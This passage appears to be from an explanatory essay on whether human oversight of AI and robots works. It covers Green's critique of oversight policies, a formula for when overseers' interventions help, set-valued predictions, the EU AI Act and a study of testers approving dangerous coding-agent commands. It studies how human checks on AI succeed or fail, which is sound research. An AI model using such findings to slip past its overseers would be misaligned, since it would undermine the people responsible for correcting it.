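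Verhagen and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a person is in control in their 2024 paper. When a robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision, the person scores a hit by taking it back and a miss by leaving it. They consider needless interventions less of a problem. But a surgeon who took back every decision would score only hits without distinguishing good decisions from bad, so a test should count needless interventions too. The robot could overlook a patient's wish in some simulated operations and handle it correctly in others. A surgeon in control would step in much more often when the robot overlooked the wish. The later firefighting experiment included a score for correct interventions, but combined it with measures of people's feelings and their memory of the robot's findings.

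### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often require human oversight without such a test. Ben Green, one of the best-known critics of this approach, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. In Sterz and colleagues' summary of the criticism, there is little evidence that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either does alone. People may trust a system too much and accept its mistakes, or trust themselves too much and override its correct outputs. Training and confidence scores help in some studies but not in others.

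If people cannot catch a system's errors, a policy of human oversight does not protect anyone. It may do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, since officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. That person is then in the "moral crumple zone", where they can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Ironically, organisations often adopt AI to improve on human judgement and then rely on human judgement to correct the AI.

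A simple calculation shows how demanding the job is. Suppose a share *p* of the machine's decisions are wrong. The overseer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, oversight improves the results only when:

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*s*

In the firefighting experiment, people took back 27% of the sensitive decisions that the more autonomous robot should have left to them. If overseers corrected errors at that rate, the machine was wrong 5% of the time, and a needless override did as much harm as an uncorrected error, overseers would have to spoil fewer than about 1.4% of the machine's correct decisions to do more good than harm. If an uncorrected error did ten times as much harm as a needless override, the limit would rise to about 14%. Oversight is therefore easiest to justify where the machine's errors are frequent or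 much more harmful than needless overrides.

Sterz and colleagues cite several cases in which operators caught automated errors, but they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Training operators on a system's errors, or asking for their own judgement first, may help them catch errors.

Another approach changes which decisions people make. A system can propose a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this made the person and system together more accurate. In triage, the system might send a mildly ill patient home but ask a doctor to choose between the ward and intensive care for a borderline one. However, the guarantee depends on there being a right answer, so nobody can calculate this probability for a choice between two patients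 when doctors disagree about what would make the choice right.

Another reply is that weak policies are at fault, not the idea of oversight. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring, at minimum, that oversight measures be capable of reducing risks. A hospital could not meet that requirement just by putting a name on a form. Green's objection would still apply if regulators checked the form and not the surgeon's performance.

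Recent results mostly support Green's doubts about performance. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with coding agents, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers had an explicit request in front of them, and refusing it did not require a subtle moral judgement. *Don't blame me* is also more recent than Green's critique, but its system never removed the correct option in the nine emergencies that had one, so the study shows little about whether people correct a machine's mistakes. None of these studies tested surgeons or other experts with a patient's life at stake, and experts may well do better.

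Sterz and colleagues describe Green's remedy as putting more of the burden on institutions, which would need evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. For the surgical robot, the hospital would run its simulated operations before the first patient and set in advance how many overlooked wishes its surgeons must catch. If they caught too few, the hospital could lengthen the countdown, display the wish, or keep the robot away from repairs that patients might refuse. If the hospital went ahead without changes, it could hardly blame the surgeon for the next unwanted repair.
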